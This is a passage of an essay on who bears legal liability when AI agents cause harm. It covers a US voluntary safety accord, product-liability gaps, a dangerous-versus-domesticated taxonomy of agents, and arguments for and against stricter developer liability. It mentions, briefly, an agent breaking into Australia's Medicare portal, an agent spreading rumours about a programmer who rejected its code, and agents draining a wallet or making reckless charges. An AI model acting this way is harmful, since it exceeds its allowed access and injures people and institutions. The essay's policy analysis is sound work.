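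In the United States, the federal government has so far relied mainly on promises and lawsuits. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement the companies signed in September. The accord gives an injured customer no new legal claim, but it could still affect negligence cases, because a judge deciding what a careful developer does could look at the standards and the auditors' findings.

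### Where the bill stops short of the developer

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) concludes that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models. One reason is that software companies usually sell their products "as is" and disclaim liability in their contract terms. Hyperdimensional notes that courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products decades ago, but that those for software still stand. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, a contract between a vendor and a business does not bind consumers. A consumer can therefore still sue the model company, but a retailer that has already compensated her may have signed away its right to recover the money.

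American developers can also dispute whether a model is a product. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) says that courts are unsure on this point, and that the companies best placed to prevent harm face the least accountability. At least one court has treated an AI system as a product, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* expects such rulings to allow claims over bad design and missing warnings.

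Some agents cause harm before anybody sells them. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was an internal OpenAI system, and even a law like the EU's Product Liability Directive would probably not have covered it, because OpenAI had not placed it on the market. The directive also compensates only natural persons, and the victim was a government agency. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive. That proposal would have made fault and causation easier to prove in ordinary negligence claims, including some that product liability does not cover.

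Srinivasan (2026) criticizes the newer laws, AB 316 and the AI Act, for assuming a fairly simple chain in which one company develops a system, another deploys it and a person uses it. An agent may deal with several other companies' services and then do something that none of the three anticipated. Srinivasan wants legislators to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring records that trace such actions.

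*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, but that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents. If the experts are right, companies have neither a regulator nor a reliable threat of damages to push them toward better limits.

### Sorting agents like dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, proposes sorting agents by how dangerous and how "domesticated" they are, where "domesticated" means that a responsible party controls them. He gives an example of each combination in *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (Harvard Gazette, 2026).

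| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread rumours about a programmer who rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's crypto wallet |

A bank's website might turn away any agent that doesn't identify its owner, as a dog's collar does, while a shop might let unknown agents browse but not buy. Weinstock's group has studied England's Charter of the Forest, first issued in 1217, as an example of detailed rules for animals. The charter is also a good precedent for limits set in advance. Where dogs might chase the king's deer, owners had to have three claws cut from each dog's forefoot. Officials inspected the dogs every third year, and an owner who had not complied paid three shillings, even if his dog had caught nothing.

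The common law went further with dangerous species. The Future of Life Institute describes a farmer who has to pay when his pet wolf escapes and kills a neighbour's chickens, even if the wolf had always been tame. The owner of a dog traditionally faced strict liability only if he knew it was dangerous. Under the dog rule, a retailer that keeps using an agent after learning it makes reckless charges would pay for the next such charge without further proof of carelessness.

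The comparison is less helpful for identifying the owner. A dog normally has one owner, and nobody sues the breeder when it bites, but at least six parties shape the refund agent, and the law has to choose between them. The categories also depend more on people's decisions than a species does, because the retailer can move the agent from the Pomeranian category to the pit bull category by giving it access to customers' cards. Weinstock worries most about agents separated from any person by thousands of layers of other agents. A collar would help there only if banks and other websites required it before the connection to a person was lost.

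Under the UK's approach to self-driving cars, liability moves from the person in the vehicle to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle is autonomous enough. Interface, a think tank, suggests a similar scale for agents. This answers Oliver's objection, since more autonomy would move liability to another company instead of removing it. But a car's autonomy is largely fixed when it is sold, while the retailer can change its agent's permissions in an afternoon. The scale would have to measure the autonomy that the provider built in, and the retailer would have to be responsible for any that it added.

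### The case against charging developers more

The Future of Life Institute has drafted two model bills for American states. Its product liability bill would treat advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, and could make everyone in the supply chain jointly liable. Its strict liability bill would make developers pay for all catastrophic harm their models cause, without requiring proof of a defect. It would also bar the defence that a model "acted on its own".

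An article in Lawfare warns that imposing liability too readily could delay useful technology, because developers don't receive all the benefits of their work. Suppose a model brings society £10 million in benefits and causes £2 million of harm, while its developer earns £1 million from it. Society gains £8 million overall, but a developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose £1 million and might not release the model. This is a real problem, though makers of medicines and cars face it too. It also seems unfair to leave the owner of a burnt kitchen uncompensated so that everyone else can benefit. A government that wants to encourage such models could pay developers directly and preserve her right to compensation.

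Kolt raises a narrower problem with the standard of care. Agency law requires more care from an agent with special skills, so an AI agent built for medicine or finance would face a higher standard than a general-purpose one. Wealthy developers might then avoid building specialised agents and leave that work to smaller companies with fewer resources to make the agents safe.

A more troubling objection, which Ramakrishnan makes in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, is that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, although society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its own runs. If each discovery could become evidence against the company, its lawyers might prefer a more limited review.

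Strict liability removes part of this incentive, because a developer that must pay regardless of what it knew gains nothing in court by staying ignorant. It can still gain by leaving a harm undiscovered, because people don't sue over a breach they haven't noticed. A duty to report incidents, which an Australian government review recommended considering, would help, especially if failing to report cost the developer more than the incident.

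Liability is also weakest against the largest harms. If an agent causes £100 billion of damage and its developer has £10 billion, the developer can lose only a tenth of that amount. However strict the rule, the developer then has too little reason to prevent such a disaster, which is the kind of harm the institute's second bill was written for. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or credible independent experts to have the power to check, during development, that companies are investigating and reducing these risks. The auditors due by 31 December could do some of this work, but under a voluntary accord no court can order a developer to follow their advice.
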